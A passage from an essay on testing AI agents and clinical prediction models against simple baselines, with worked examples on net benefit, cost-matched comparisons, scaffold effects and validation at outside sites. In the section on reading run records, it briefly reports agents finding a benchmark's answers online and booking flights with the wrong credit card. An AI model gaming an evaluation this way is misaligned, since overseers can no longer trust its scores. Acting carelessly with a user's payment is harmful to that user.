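Epic's loss to NEWS is less certain than its loss to eCART. The Yale study used the scores that Epic's software had produced live, but calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored records, which may contain corrections that weren't available at the time. Churpek and colleagues measured this effect for eCART at one health system, where recalculating the scores raised the AUC from 0.817 to 0.825. That gain is too small to explain eCART's lead of 0.087 over Epic's index, but a similar gain could explain a good part of NEWS's lead of 0.021.

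Results from Michigan also favour Epic's index slightly. Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, tested it on 21,740 stays of patients without COVID-19. The index had an AUC of 0.763 per individual score, against 0.745 for NEWS. Per stay, the figures were 0.803 and 0.797, a difference that could be chance. The team's own model, PICTURE, beat both with an AUC of 0.859 per stay. In both studies, the model built by the researchers came first. A hospital should give more weight to a test by people who built none of the models, though both results could still be correct.

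Edelson and colleagues mention a third comparison, at Vanderbilt University, in which Epic's index also appeared to outperform NEWS. That study counted a call to the hospital's rapid response team as deterioration. If staff could see Epic's score, a high score might have prompted the call, which the study would then have counted as a correct prediction.

Together, these studies suggest that Epic's index and NEWS rank patients about equally well. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled seven outside studies of the index and got an AUC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own three sites. The index therefore passed the outside tests that Epic's first sepsis model had failed. But a hospital that looked only at those tests would not have known that NEWS, a free score that staff can work out without a computer, does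 about as well.

### COVID-19 models against age or oxygen level

An even simpler baseline matched the models that researchers rushed out in the first months of COVID-19. A continually updated review had listed 145 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course by the time Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) reported their results in *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*. They rebuilt 22 models that predict the course of the disease, 17 of them made specifically for COVID-19, and tested them on 411 adults admitted to University College Hospital in London between February and April 2020. Of these patients, 180 deteriorated, meaning that they either died (115 patients) or needed breathing support beyond ordinary oxygen.

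The researchers also tested how well each of five facts, chosen in advance, predicted the outcomes on its own. These included the patient's age, frailty and oxygen level on arrival while breathing ordinary air.

| Outcome | Best models | Best single fact |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.78 | 0.76 (oxygen level) |
| Death | 0.76 | 0.76 (age) |

These figures are AUCs. Some models scored far lower, and the worst had an AUC of 0.56. Two models tied for best at predicting deterioration. One was NEWS2, which includes oxygen level, and the other combined NEWS2 with age and four blood tests. The two best models for predicting death both included age. The other variables added little to the most informative one, much as we would expect from Dawes's arithmetic for overlapping variables.

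The two rows cover different periods because the researchers tested each model over the period it was designed for. NEWS2's 0.78 is for deterioration within a day, whereas the 0.76 for oxygen level covers the whole hospital stay. This favours NEWS2, since later events are generally harder to predict, but choosing the best of five facts after seeing the results slightly favours the baseline.

The study included only 411 patients from one hospital, so the 95% intervals extend about 0.05 either side of most AUCs, and one of the models may have been somewhat better than age or oxygen level. Some models also used blood tests that more than half the patients hadn't had, so the researchers had to estimate the missing results. They could not test models that needed CT scans. Gupta and colleagues therefore didn't prove that no COVID-19 model can beat a single predictor. But a doctor already knows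 a patient's age and can measure oxygen in seconds, so developers needed to show that their models did better, and this study didn't show that any of the 22 did.

### How a weak baseline flatters a system

Epic's index beat MEWS by 0.05 at the Yale hospitals but lost to NEWS by 0.02, so whether it beats a simple score depends on which one the tester picks. A vendor could truthfully report only the comparison with MEWS, and the buyer would conclude that AI had beaten the simple method. NEWS is no harder to use than MEWS, so a fair test would include it.

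A baseline can also be weak because nobody tried to make it work well. If an agent gets the retailer's full refund policy and a dozen worked examples, while the single model call gets one sentence of instructions, the test measures the value of the policy and the examples. The agent and the baseline should have the same information, and the tester should spend some time improving the baseline's prompt. Rules and scores can also be hard to compare fairly. At the Yale hospitals, the target sensitivity was about 51%, and the closest MEWS could get was 44%. Its alerts were right more often than those of Epic's index, but Edelson and colleagues warn that this may be misleading, because a score that catches fewer cases can more easily avoid false alarms.

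Research on code evolution suggests that this is a problem in AI too. In code evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, building on earlier attempts. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, note that many of these systems are complicated and that their developers typically don't compare them with simpler alternatives. Two simple methods they tried matched or beat the existing systems in all four areas tested: improving mathematical bounds, designing scaffolds for agents, writing optimisation algorithms and entering machine learning competitions. They also found that expert knowledge in the prompt can make a search much more efficient, so a developer may credit the search method with a gain that came from the prompt.

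Some developers do compare their systems with baselines. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) tested its method of choosing which earlier program to build on, which favours better programs without always taking the best. This method beat random search and hill climbing on a circle-packing problem. The baselines were versions of the developers' own system with one part changed, so the test is good evidence that the part helps within that system. It is weaker evidence that the whole system beats a simple method that someone has worked to improve, which is the comparison Gideoni and colleagues made.

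### Net benefit

A system can rank cases better than its baselines and still do more harm than good. Net benefit puts true positives and false positives on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to the profit of a wine importer, who must convert costs in euros into dollars before subtracting them from sales. True positives correspond to the income and false positives to the costs, and the exchange rate depends on how much harm a false positive does.

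The exchange rate comes from a threshold probability *t*, the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. For *n* patients,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. That doctor accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer found, so each unnecessary biopsy counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

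Sometimes the harms are known well enough to calculate the threshold. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. For someone with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%.

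The second version of Epic's sepsis model shows how much the threshold matters. At the University of Michigan, with the alert set to catch 60% of cases, the results from Wong and colleagues imply that 1,000 encounters include 41 cases of sepsis, of which the alert catches about 25, and 163 false alarms. If the hospital accepts nine false alarms per catch, the net benefit per 1,000 encounters is

$$25 - \frac{163}{9} \approx 7$$

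The alert is then worth as much as a perfect one that catches seven cases and never raises a false alarm. If the hospital accepts only four false alarms per catch, the result is

$$25 - \frac{163}{4} \approx -16$$

and the hospital would do better to have no alert. The table adds the other obvious baseline, which is to check every patient for sepsis.

| False alarms accepted per catch | Threshold | Alert | Check nobody | Check everybody |
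|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 23 | 0 | 31 |
| 9 | 10% | 7 | 0 | −66 |
| 4 | 20% | −16 | 0 | −199 |

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives a shortcut that avoids most of this arithmetic. An alert beats checking nobody exactly when its positive predictive value is above the threshold. At Michigan the positive predictive value is 13%, so the alert beats checking nobody at a threshold of 10% but not at 20%. An alert beats checking everybody exactly when the share of true cases among unflagged patients is below the threshold. At Michigan that share is about 2% (16 of 812). The alert therefore beats both baselines at thresholds between about 2% and 13%.

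The negative result applies to only one alert threshold. A hospital that accepts only four false alarms per case caught could raise the threshold, which would give fewer alarms and probably a higher share of real ones. The calculation also counts each patient once, but nurses may have to respond to every alert. Michigan has about 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, so by that count the alert would help only a hospital that accepts about 34 false alarms per case caught.

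Checking nobody is also an easy baseline to beat, because no hospital works that way. Doctors already find many cases of sepsis without an alert, but the net benefit calculation counts cases the alert flags in full, even if doctors would have found them just as early. The alert should have a higher net benefit than the current process, or than a simple rule such as SIRS, on the same patients.

Researchers usually calculate net benefit at a range of thresholds and plot it as a decision curve, since hospitals and patients weigh the harms differently. Gupta and colleagues did this for thresholds up to 50% and found that none of the 22 COVID-19 models was consistently better than age or oxygen level. Van Calster and colleagues consider a measure such as net benefit essential in any report on a medical prediction model, alongside AUC and a calibration plot.

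Specialists differ on how to treat uncertainty in these curves. Vickers and colleagues say that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference isn't statistically significant, just as someone in a hurry would take the bus that has been faster on average. Hoessly advises showing the uncertainty at each threshold. Hoessly's advice is safer for a buyer because replacing a working process with an agent, unlike switching buses, costs money and is hard to undo.

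The retailer can use the same method, counting a correctly refused request as a true positive and a wrongly refused one as a false positive. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 requests deserve refusal. The two-condition rule correctly refuses 100, misses 50 and wrongly refuses 40, so it makes 90 mistakes. The agent correctly refuses 130, misses 20 and wrongly refuses 60, so it makes 80. The agent is more accurate, at 92% against 91%. But if losing an honest customer's goodwill costs twice as much as paying an undeserved refund, the rule's net benefit is 100 − 2 × 40 = 20 and the agent's is 130 − 2 × 60 = 10, so the retailer should keep the rule.

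### When a baseline adds little

Some results need no baseline because it is already known how the alternatives did. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Specialists such as the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on it for years without settling it, so the proof had already beaten every earlier attempt, and running a regression or a simple script on the same problem would have been pointless.

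This exception applies only when people can check the result without comparing it with anything, and when many capable people have tried and failed to solve the problem. A refund decision meets neither condition. Even when both are met, a single proof does not show how often the same system would succeed on other problems.

A baseline is also useful when a developer claims that a particular method was necessary. A new mathematical bound is valid however somebody found it, and anyone can compare it with the old record. But Gideoni and colleagues found that simple methods could match elaborate code evolution on problems of this kind. A company would want to see what a simple method finds before paying for the elaborate system.

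## Comparing the agent with its baselines at equal cost

The retailer still has to decide how much the agent and each baseline may spend, since extra attempts alone can raise a score. *AI Agents That Matter* cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Using the same model throughout, AlphaCode solved almost no problems on the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

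### Retrying as a rival to elaborate agents

In 2024, *AI Agents That Matter* re-ran three published coding agents five times each on the HumanEval programming problems. When a program failed the example tests supplied with a problem, LDB debugged it, LATS explored alternative versions, and Reflexion wrote a note about what had gone wrong and then tried again.

The baselines had none of these components. The first ran the model up to five times, stopping when a program passed the example tests. The second, warming, did the same but raised the model's temperature setting with each attempt to make its answers more varied. The third, escalation, started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

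Warming was about as accurate as the best agent, with no significant difference between them. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than a version of LDB built on GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much. None of the papers that proposed the agents had tried these baselines, so readers had credited the gains to planning and reflection without good evidence.

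This result depends on the example tests, which determine when the program stops retrying. A refund request has no such test. HumanEval is also easy, and *AI Agents That Matter* did not settle whether planning and debugging help on harder programming tasks. Later studies disagree on whether they do.

### Holding everything else fixed

To find out what a scaffold contributes, the tester has to give both methods the same model, tasks, tools and information. Keeping the model fixed can be hard because some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, and resellers may serve differently compressed versions under one name, as Kapoor and colleagues found while building the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It is safer to run both methods in the same week, through the same provider and with the same reasoning settings.

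Information in the prompt can matter as much as the method. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve, a code evolution system, on a circle-packing problem. It reached the published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Six runs are too few to measure how much the hints help, but it is safer to give the agent and the baseline the same hints, and to spend as many hours improving the baseline as the agent.

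The right measure of cost depends on who is asking. *AI Agents That Matter* recommends computing power for researchers comparing models, because prices change, and dollars for buyers, because dollars are what they pay. The choice affects the result. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and tokens (the pieces of text that models process) on three of eight benchmarks, but between accuracy and dollars on only one. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. A tester should therefore record tokens, dollars, running time and the date. The cost per solved task should include the money spent on failures:

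$$\text{cost per solved task} = \frac{\text{total spent on all tasks}}{\text{number of tasks solved}}$$

A tester can compare methods at equal cost in two ways. One is to give every method the same budget. A cheap baseline should then be free to spend what it has left, for instance on more attempts and a vote among the answers. The other is to let each method spend its usual amount and plot accuracy against cost. The Pareto frontier consists of the methods that no other method or mixture of methods beats on both accuracy and cost, and a buyer can ignore the rest.

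Mixtures of agents count because a buyer can send some cases to one agent and some to another. Suppose agent A solves 60% of cases at 10 cents each and agent B solves 80% at 50 cents. Sending each case to A or B with equal probability would solve 70% at 30 cents per case, on average. An agent that solves 68% at 35 cents is then a bad purchase, even though neither A nor B beats it on both accuracy and cost.

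Kapoor and colleagues drew such plots for nine models on nine benchmarks, using 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier, and the most expensive model was on it for only one benchmark. On a benchmark of live websites, the Browser-Use agent cost $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4, while SeeAct, an older agent, cost $171 with GPT-5. Their accuracy differed by two percentage points, though the two agents used different models as well as different scaffolds. A higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

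### Reading the run records

A score can also be wrong for reasons that only the run records reveal. The leaderboard was going to include an agent that came with the official code for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The agent's prompt contained worked examples, some of which were actual tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, when they used language models to search the records, and they excluded the agent from their analysis.

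The records also contained eight cases of agents finding a benchmark's answers online. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, which a benchmark may score the same as declining to answer. On three benchmarks, roughly 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. If these obstacles affect one scaffold more often than another, they distort the comparison. Testers should read the baseline's records as closely as the agent's, since a baseline that fails because of a misnamed file makes the agent look better by comparison.

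### The refund agent against the rule

The retailer runs the agent and the two-condition rule on the same 1,000 audited requests. The agent gets 88% right, below the vendor's advertised 92%, and the rule gets 91%.

| | Rule right | Rule wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 840 | 40 | 880 |
| Agent wrong | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

As before, only the requests that one method got right and the other got wrong matter, and here there are 110 of them. Let *b* be the number that only the agent got right, *c* the number that only the rule got right, and *n* the number of requests. The difference in accuracy and its approximate 95% interval are

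$$d = \frac{b - c}{n} \qquad\qquad d \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b - c)^2 / n}}{n}$$

With the retailer's figures,

$$\frac{40 - 70}{1000} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{110 - 0.9}}{1000} = -0.030 \pm 0.020$$

The agent is 3 points worse than the rule, with an interval from about 5 points to 1 point worse. The whole interval is below zero, so the result is unlikely to be due to which requests the retailer happened to sample.

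If the retailer treated the two scores as coming from separate samples, the interval would widen to between 5.7 and 0.3 points worse. The retailer would then need about 1,700 requests for each method to match the precision it gets from 1,000 shared ones. Pairing the scores by request helps because many requests are easy for both the agent and the rule.

The formula assumes that the requests are independent. Five runs on each of 200 requests give less information than one run on each of 1,000 requests, because an agent that fails a request once will probably fail it again. The tester should average the runs for each request and calculate the interval from the 200 averages. This interval still doesn't account for the auditors' mistakes.

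The rule is more accurate and costs almost nothing to run, so the agent shouldn't replace it at any price, but it could still be useful as a second opinion. If every decision is to approve or refuse, the agent and the rule agree on 890 requests and are right on 840 of them, or 94%. The retailer could accept the decisions they agree on and send the other 110 requests to a clerk. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the agent costs and how well clerks decide the disputed requests, which are probably harder than average.

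### Results in which simple agents kept up

By 2025, developers of web agents were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) wrote a trivial agent that searched Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks. They then built a harder benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, told the agents not to use Google, and had at least two people grade every run.

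| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct (early 2024) | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Three newer agents did no better than SeeAct, and with 300 tasks the differences among the bottom four could easily be due to chance. The top two agents were clearly better than SeeAct. Xue and colleagues compared whole products that used different models, and did not match their costs. Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed. Anthropic's agent went from 29.0% to 56.3% between versions 3.5 and 3.7, which suggests that better models can bring large gains, although its scaffold may have changed too.

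For coding, the best-known minimal agent is mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of Python that let a model run commands in a loop. Guo and colleagues list it at 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.5. OpenHands, which adds a file editor, a web browser and other tools, reached 77.6% with the same model. The difference is 4 tasks out of 500. Even if the two agents' results differed on only 40 tasks, the paired confidence interval would run from about 2 points in favour of mini-SWE-agent to 3 points in favour of OpenHands.

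This evidence is weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues collected the scores from public sources, warn that settings differ between them, and give no cost for either agent. The 76.8% comes from a run with extended reasoning, and the same source lists 74.4% with medium reasoning. The benchmark is also of little use for comparing scaffolds on the newest models. According to Vals AI's archived *SWE-bench Verified* page (September 2026), Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent, so a more elaborate scaffold could add at most 3 points. The benchmark also has known faults and leaked answers.

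Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran a more controlled comparison. They gave two models the same 50 command-line tasks in three open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK), with nearly identical instructions and a 15-minute limit. Pass rates ranged from 38% to 50%. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and the interval for that largest difference ran from zero to 18 points.

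Their headline result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The size of this gap is doubtful because Goose's reported total with one of the models is only about 750 tokens per turn. That seems too low for an agent, which normally sends its instructions and the conversation so far to the model at every turn. Goose may count tokens differently, and Vats and Golev mention accounting as a possible cause. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK reported tokens in the same way and had equal pass rates, but OpenHands-SDK used 27% fewer tokens per solved task with one model and 45% fewer with the other. This is a more believable estimate of how much a scaffold can affect cost without affecting accuracy, though a rough one because there were only 50 tasks.

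### Simple baselines for code evolution, domain by domain

A February 2026 study by Gideoni and colleagues matched budgets more carefully than most. One baseline samples many programs independently from a model and keeps the best. The other, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, and has it generate another batch. The central idea of code evolution is to favour the better programs when choosing what to build on, and neither baseline does this.

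| Domain | Budget for each method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds, 9 problems | $20 per problem | Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 6, independent sampling on 4 |
| Scaffolds for competition maths | About 50 to 90 scaffold tests | Independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve did about equally well, and a simple vote beat both |
| Optimisation algorithms, 10 problems | 50 programs per problem | Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 |
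| Machine learning contests, 10 contests | 24 hours per contest | Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a purpose-built system, on 6, and independent sampling on 2 |

The results are stronger evidence that simple sampling matches the complicated systems than that it beats them. Winning six contests out of ten is close to a coin toss, and ShinkaEvolve ran only once per mathematical problem because the runs were expensive. But the results also give little sign that the complicated systems beat simple sampling.

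One experiment suggests that the gains come instead from how people formulate the problem. On the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, every method improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions. With the same $20, every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement almost 20 times as large as the first.

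### One agent or several

Systems that divide a task among several agents, such as a planner, workers and a critic, usually use more computing power than one agent working alone. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) therefore gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning. They used four models to compare a single agent with five multi-agent designs, including a debate and a chain of workers, on questions that required combining several facts about the world.

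With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct, the debate 38.0% and the chain 37.6%. With 100 tokens, the debate led 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models barely reasoned on so small a budget. At larger budgets, they found that the single agent was best or statistically tied with the best.

They also give a theoretical reason. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that one agent writes from *C* and passes to another. Because *M* is derived from *C*, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

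$$I(Y; C) \geq I(Y; M)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so an agent that sees everything could always do at least as well as one that sees only the summary.

The theorem describes the best possible use of the information, and real models fall short of that. A model may miss an answer among hundreds of irrelevant pages but find it in a good summary. Tran and Kiela accept this and predict that several agents become competitive when a single agent uses its material poorly. The theorem also doesn't account for the work of reaching an answer. For example, a proof adds no information to its axioms, but it helps readers decide whether the conclusion is true.

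In these experiments, Google's Gemini models did not follow the token budgets reliably, and the multi-agent designs got more visible reasoning out of them than the single agent did. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of questions, the debate and the chain each scored 66%, against 60% for the single agent, and the extra reasoning may explain that lead. The agents also answered from memory without tools, so the study provides little evidence about several agents sharing hours of web research. Tran and Kiela cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that multiple agents helped mainly with weaker models and in harder settings, and that the benefits shrank or reversed as models improved.

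### Results in which elaborate scaffolds won

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, released in June 2026. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that require searching the web, reading files and combining the information. Jason Starace, an independent researcher, published the predictions and design before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts per question.

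In one scaffold, the model alternated between thinking and acting in a plain loop. In another, it wrote a plan and then carried it out in a fresh session. The most elaborate scaffold used a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions.

| Model | Gap, counting crashed runs as failures | Gap, leaving out runs hit by a software fault |
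|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. But on the harder questions, Opus, the most capable Anthropic model, gained the most from it. Excluding the faulty runs, Opus scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. That scaffold also beat the plain loop for Sonnet and Haiku, but its advantages for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were small enough to be due to chance. Gemini did best with the written plan, at 86%.

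Extra spending doesn't explain these gains. On the harder questions, the plain loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for the three-role scaffold and 6 for the written plan, and it also produced the most text. Gemini with a written plan had the lowest cost per correct answer, at $0.23, but Sonnet in the three-role scaffold had the highest on those questions, at $1.20.

The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. The plain loop had an interactive browser instead of web search and no text editor, which may explain some of the gap. Starace acknowledges this and regards the comparison between the two structured scaffolds as the one that isn't confounded by tools, since they shared the same ones. The software fault arose when Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages returned an unexpected error. Questions that lead an agent to pages that won't load may be harder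 than average. If so, leaving out those runs overstates the structured scaffolds' scores, and Opus's real gain is between 14 and 28 points. Starace also turned off the models' own reasoning to save money, and a model that plans before it acts may gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard also found that specialised scaffolds, each built for a particular benchmark, were usually more accurate than a general-purpose one using the same models. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so it might have matched the specialised ones on an equal budget.

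Large gaps also appear on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with entries in at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 13.6 points. The minimal agent did badly here, with GPT-5 scoring 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Different teams submitted these leaderboard entries, so the comparisons are not controlled. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% in the Meta-Harness scaffold and 62.9% in the simpler Terminus 2, but the median run in Meta-Harness read over nine times as many tokens.

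Scaffolds still matter with stronger models. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In one setup, the agent was told to stop and report when it was in difficulty, and a script then told it to continue. This raised its average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points. A scaffold designed for these games did better still, without giving the model any extra rules or solutions. Letting a script decide when to restart a lost game was enough to close 34% to 60% of the gap. The gains came with higher token costs, and Rodionov says the experiments can't separate the effect of better procedures from that of more computing.

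Automatic scaffold design can also work. *ReCreate* has one agent read the records of another's runs and rewrite its scaffold. With GPT-5 mini, the resulting scaffolds beat human-designed agents on average in all four domains tested. *ReCreate* used separate tasks for the final test, which guards against some of the problems of choosing a scaffold by its score. Even a simple change can help. In one example, agents kept submitting empty patches, and adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by over 2%.

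### What might reconcile the findings

Task difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement. If a model can solve nearly every task in a plain loop, a better scaffold can add little, and if the tasks are far beyond the model, no scaffold will help much. Excluding the faulty runs, Opus's gap on GAIA was 3 points on the easier questions and 28 on the harder ones. HumanEval was already easy for the models of 2024, and SWE-bench Verified is easy for those of late 2026. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that for a given model and set of tasks, success rises with the scaffold's complexity and then levels off, but it presents this as an intuition and doesn't test it.

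Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku, the weakest of the Anthropic models, had a gap of about 25 points even on the easier questions. The scaffold that plans first hurt Haiku there, with only 22.6% of answers correct. Planning seems to help only a model that can write a good plan and follow it.

A scaffold's effect also depends on the model's family. The three-role scaffold helped Anthropic's models much more clearly than Google's or OpenAI's. On live websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. An engineer who tests a scaffold with one company's model therefore learns little about how it will work with another's. It isn't clear how often the choice of scaffold changes which model scores higher. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which rankings reversed between scaffolds,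 while *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which rankings stayed stable.

A very weak scaffold can also make a model look less capable than it is. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the same model produced only plans in a weak scaffold but usable data-selection policies in a strong one. The paper notes that an open instruction tests whether an agent can discover a method, while a detailed scaffold tests whether it can carry one out.

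Noise can create gains where none exist. Suppose a developer tries 50 scaffolds that are all equally good, each with a 40% chance of answering any question correctly, and tests each on its own 100 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 5 points. The best of 50 such scores will be, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the true value:

$$40\% + 2.25 \times 4.9\% \approx 51\%$$

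The developer would report an 11-point improvement that disappears on new questions.

Gideoni and colleagues saw something similar when systems searched for scaffolds to answer questions from a mathematics competition. The scaffolds that won on the 2024 questions lost more than 10 points on the 2025 ones. A simple majority vote, which nobody had selected for its score, lost about 5 points, so the harder exam explains only part of the drop. When the researchers ran the winning scaffolds ten times instead of three, the scaffolds' scores fell even on the 2024 questions.

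The remedy is to test the leading candidates again. Gideoni and colleagues suggest giving every scaffold a small test, running the top 20% on a larger one, and basing the final figure on at least 300 answers. They estimate that this costs half as much as giving every scaffold the larger test. With this procedure and a stricter way of comparing runs, the search stopped choosing scaffolds that had scored well by luck. The scaffold found by independent sampling did about as well as a majority vote, which takes the most common answer after asking the same question ten times.

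## Testing away from the place where the system was built

The vendor's advertised 92% could be honest even though the refund agent scored 88% at the retailer. The vendor's existing clients have different customers and policies, and companies that got poor results have probably left.

### What changes between sites

Cases differ from place to place. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. In specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% in the others. The models had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95 in the specialist centres and 0.85 to 0.93 in the others. A different base rate also changes how many alarms are real and how accurate a trivial baseline is. Approving every refund request is right 85% of the time at the first retailer, but would be right only 60% of the time at a shop where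 60% of requests deserve approval.

Sites also record the same fact differently. In another ovarian study, 40 clinicians examined 2,407 patients, and the share each recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20%. Those who reported high rates had asked more thoroughly, and the clinicians didn't all agree on what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that used this variable would receive slightly different information from each clinician. More careful measurement can even make a model perform worse if it was fitted to careless records.

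Youssef, Pencina and colleagues point out in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) that the same recommendation can lead to different actions in different hospitals, so a model may be equally accurate in two places but useful in only one. Acting on a prediction can also distort its measured accuracy. If an alert prompts treatment that prevents the illness, the correct warning counts as a false alarm.

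One model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 illustrates the combined effect. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range to expect for a new group, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, with a prediction interval of 23 to 189.

### Later periods, new places and new kinds of case

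*Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023) divides outside tests into those on a later period, those in a new place and those in a new domain, meaning a different kind of patient or setting. The same division works for coding agents.

| What changes | In medicine | For a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Period | The same hospital's patients in a later year | Issues in the same codebase, opened after the model's training ended |
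| Place | Another hospital | Another company's codebase |
| Domain | Children instead of adults, or a nursing home instead of a hospital | Another programming language, or users who can't program |

A hospital that built a model for its own use mainly needs to know whether the model still works in a later period, while a hospital that buys the model needs a test on its own patients. Some tests are unnecessary. For example, a model that guides prostate biopsies doesn't need testing in other domains because it has little use there.

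A test on a later period should check calibration as well as AUC. Van Calster and colleagues describe models of acute kidney injury that, like EuroSCORE, kept their AUC while increasingly overestimating the risk, in their case over nine years.

According to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a test is stronger the more its patients differ from those used to build the tool. To expose failures, a tester should therefore list what the system might depend on, such as a brand of scanner or a 30-day return period, and choose sites where those things are different. At least one site should be fairly ordinary, because a failure somewhere very unusual doesn't show that the system fails where most people would use it. The tester should also name the sites in advance and report the results from all of them, so that a vendor with results from ten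 sites can't publish only the best one.

Each site also needs enough cases of the rarer outcome, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200. Getting 100 takes 5,000 patients if 2% of them have the outcome, and about 670 requests at the first retailer, where 15% of requests deserve refusal.

Developers with data from several sites can run a version of this test themselves. They build the system with data from all sites but one, test it on the site they left out, and repeat until they have left out each site once.

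### Schizophrenia models that failed in other trials

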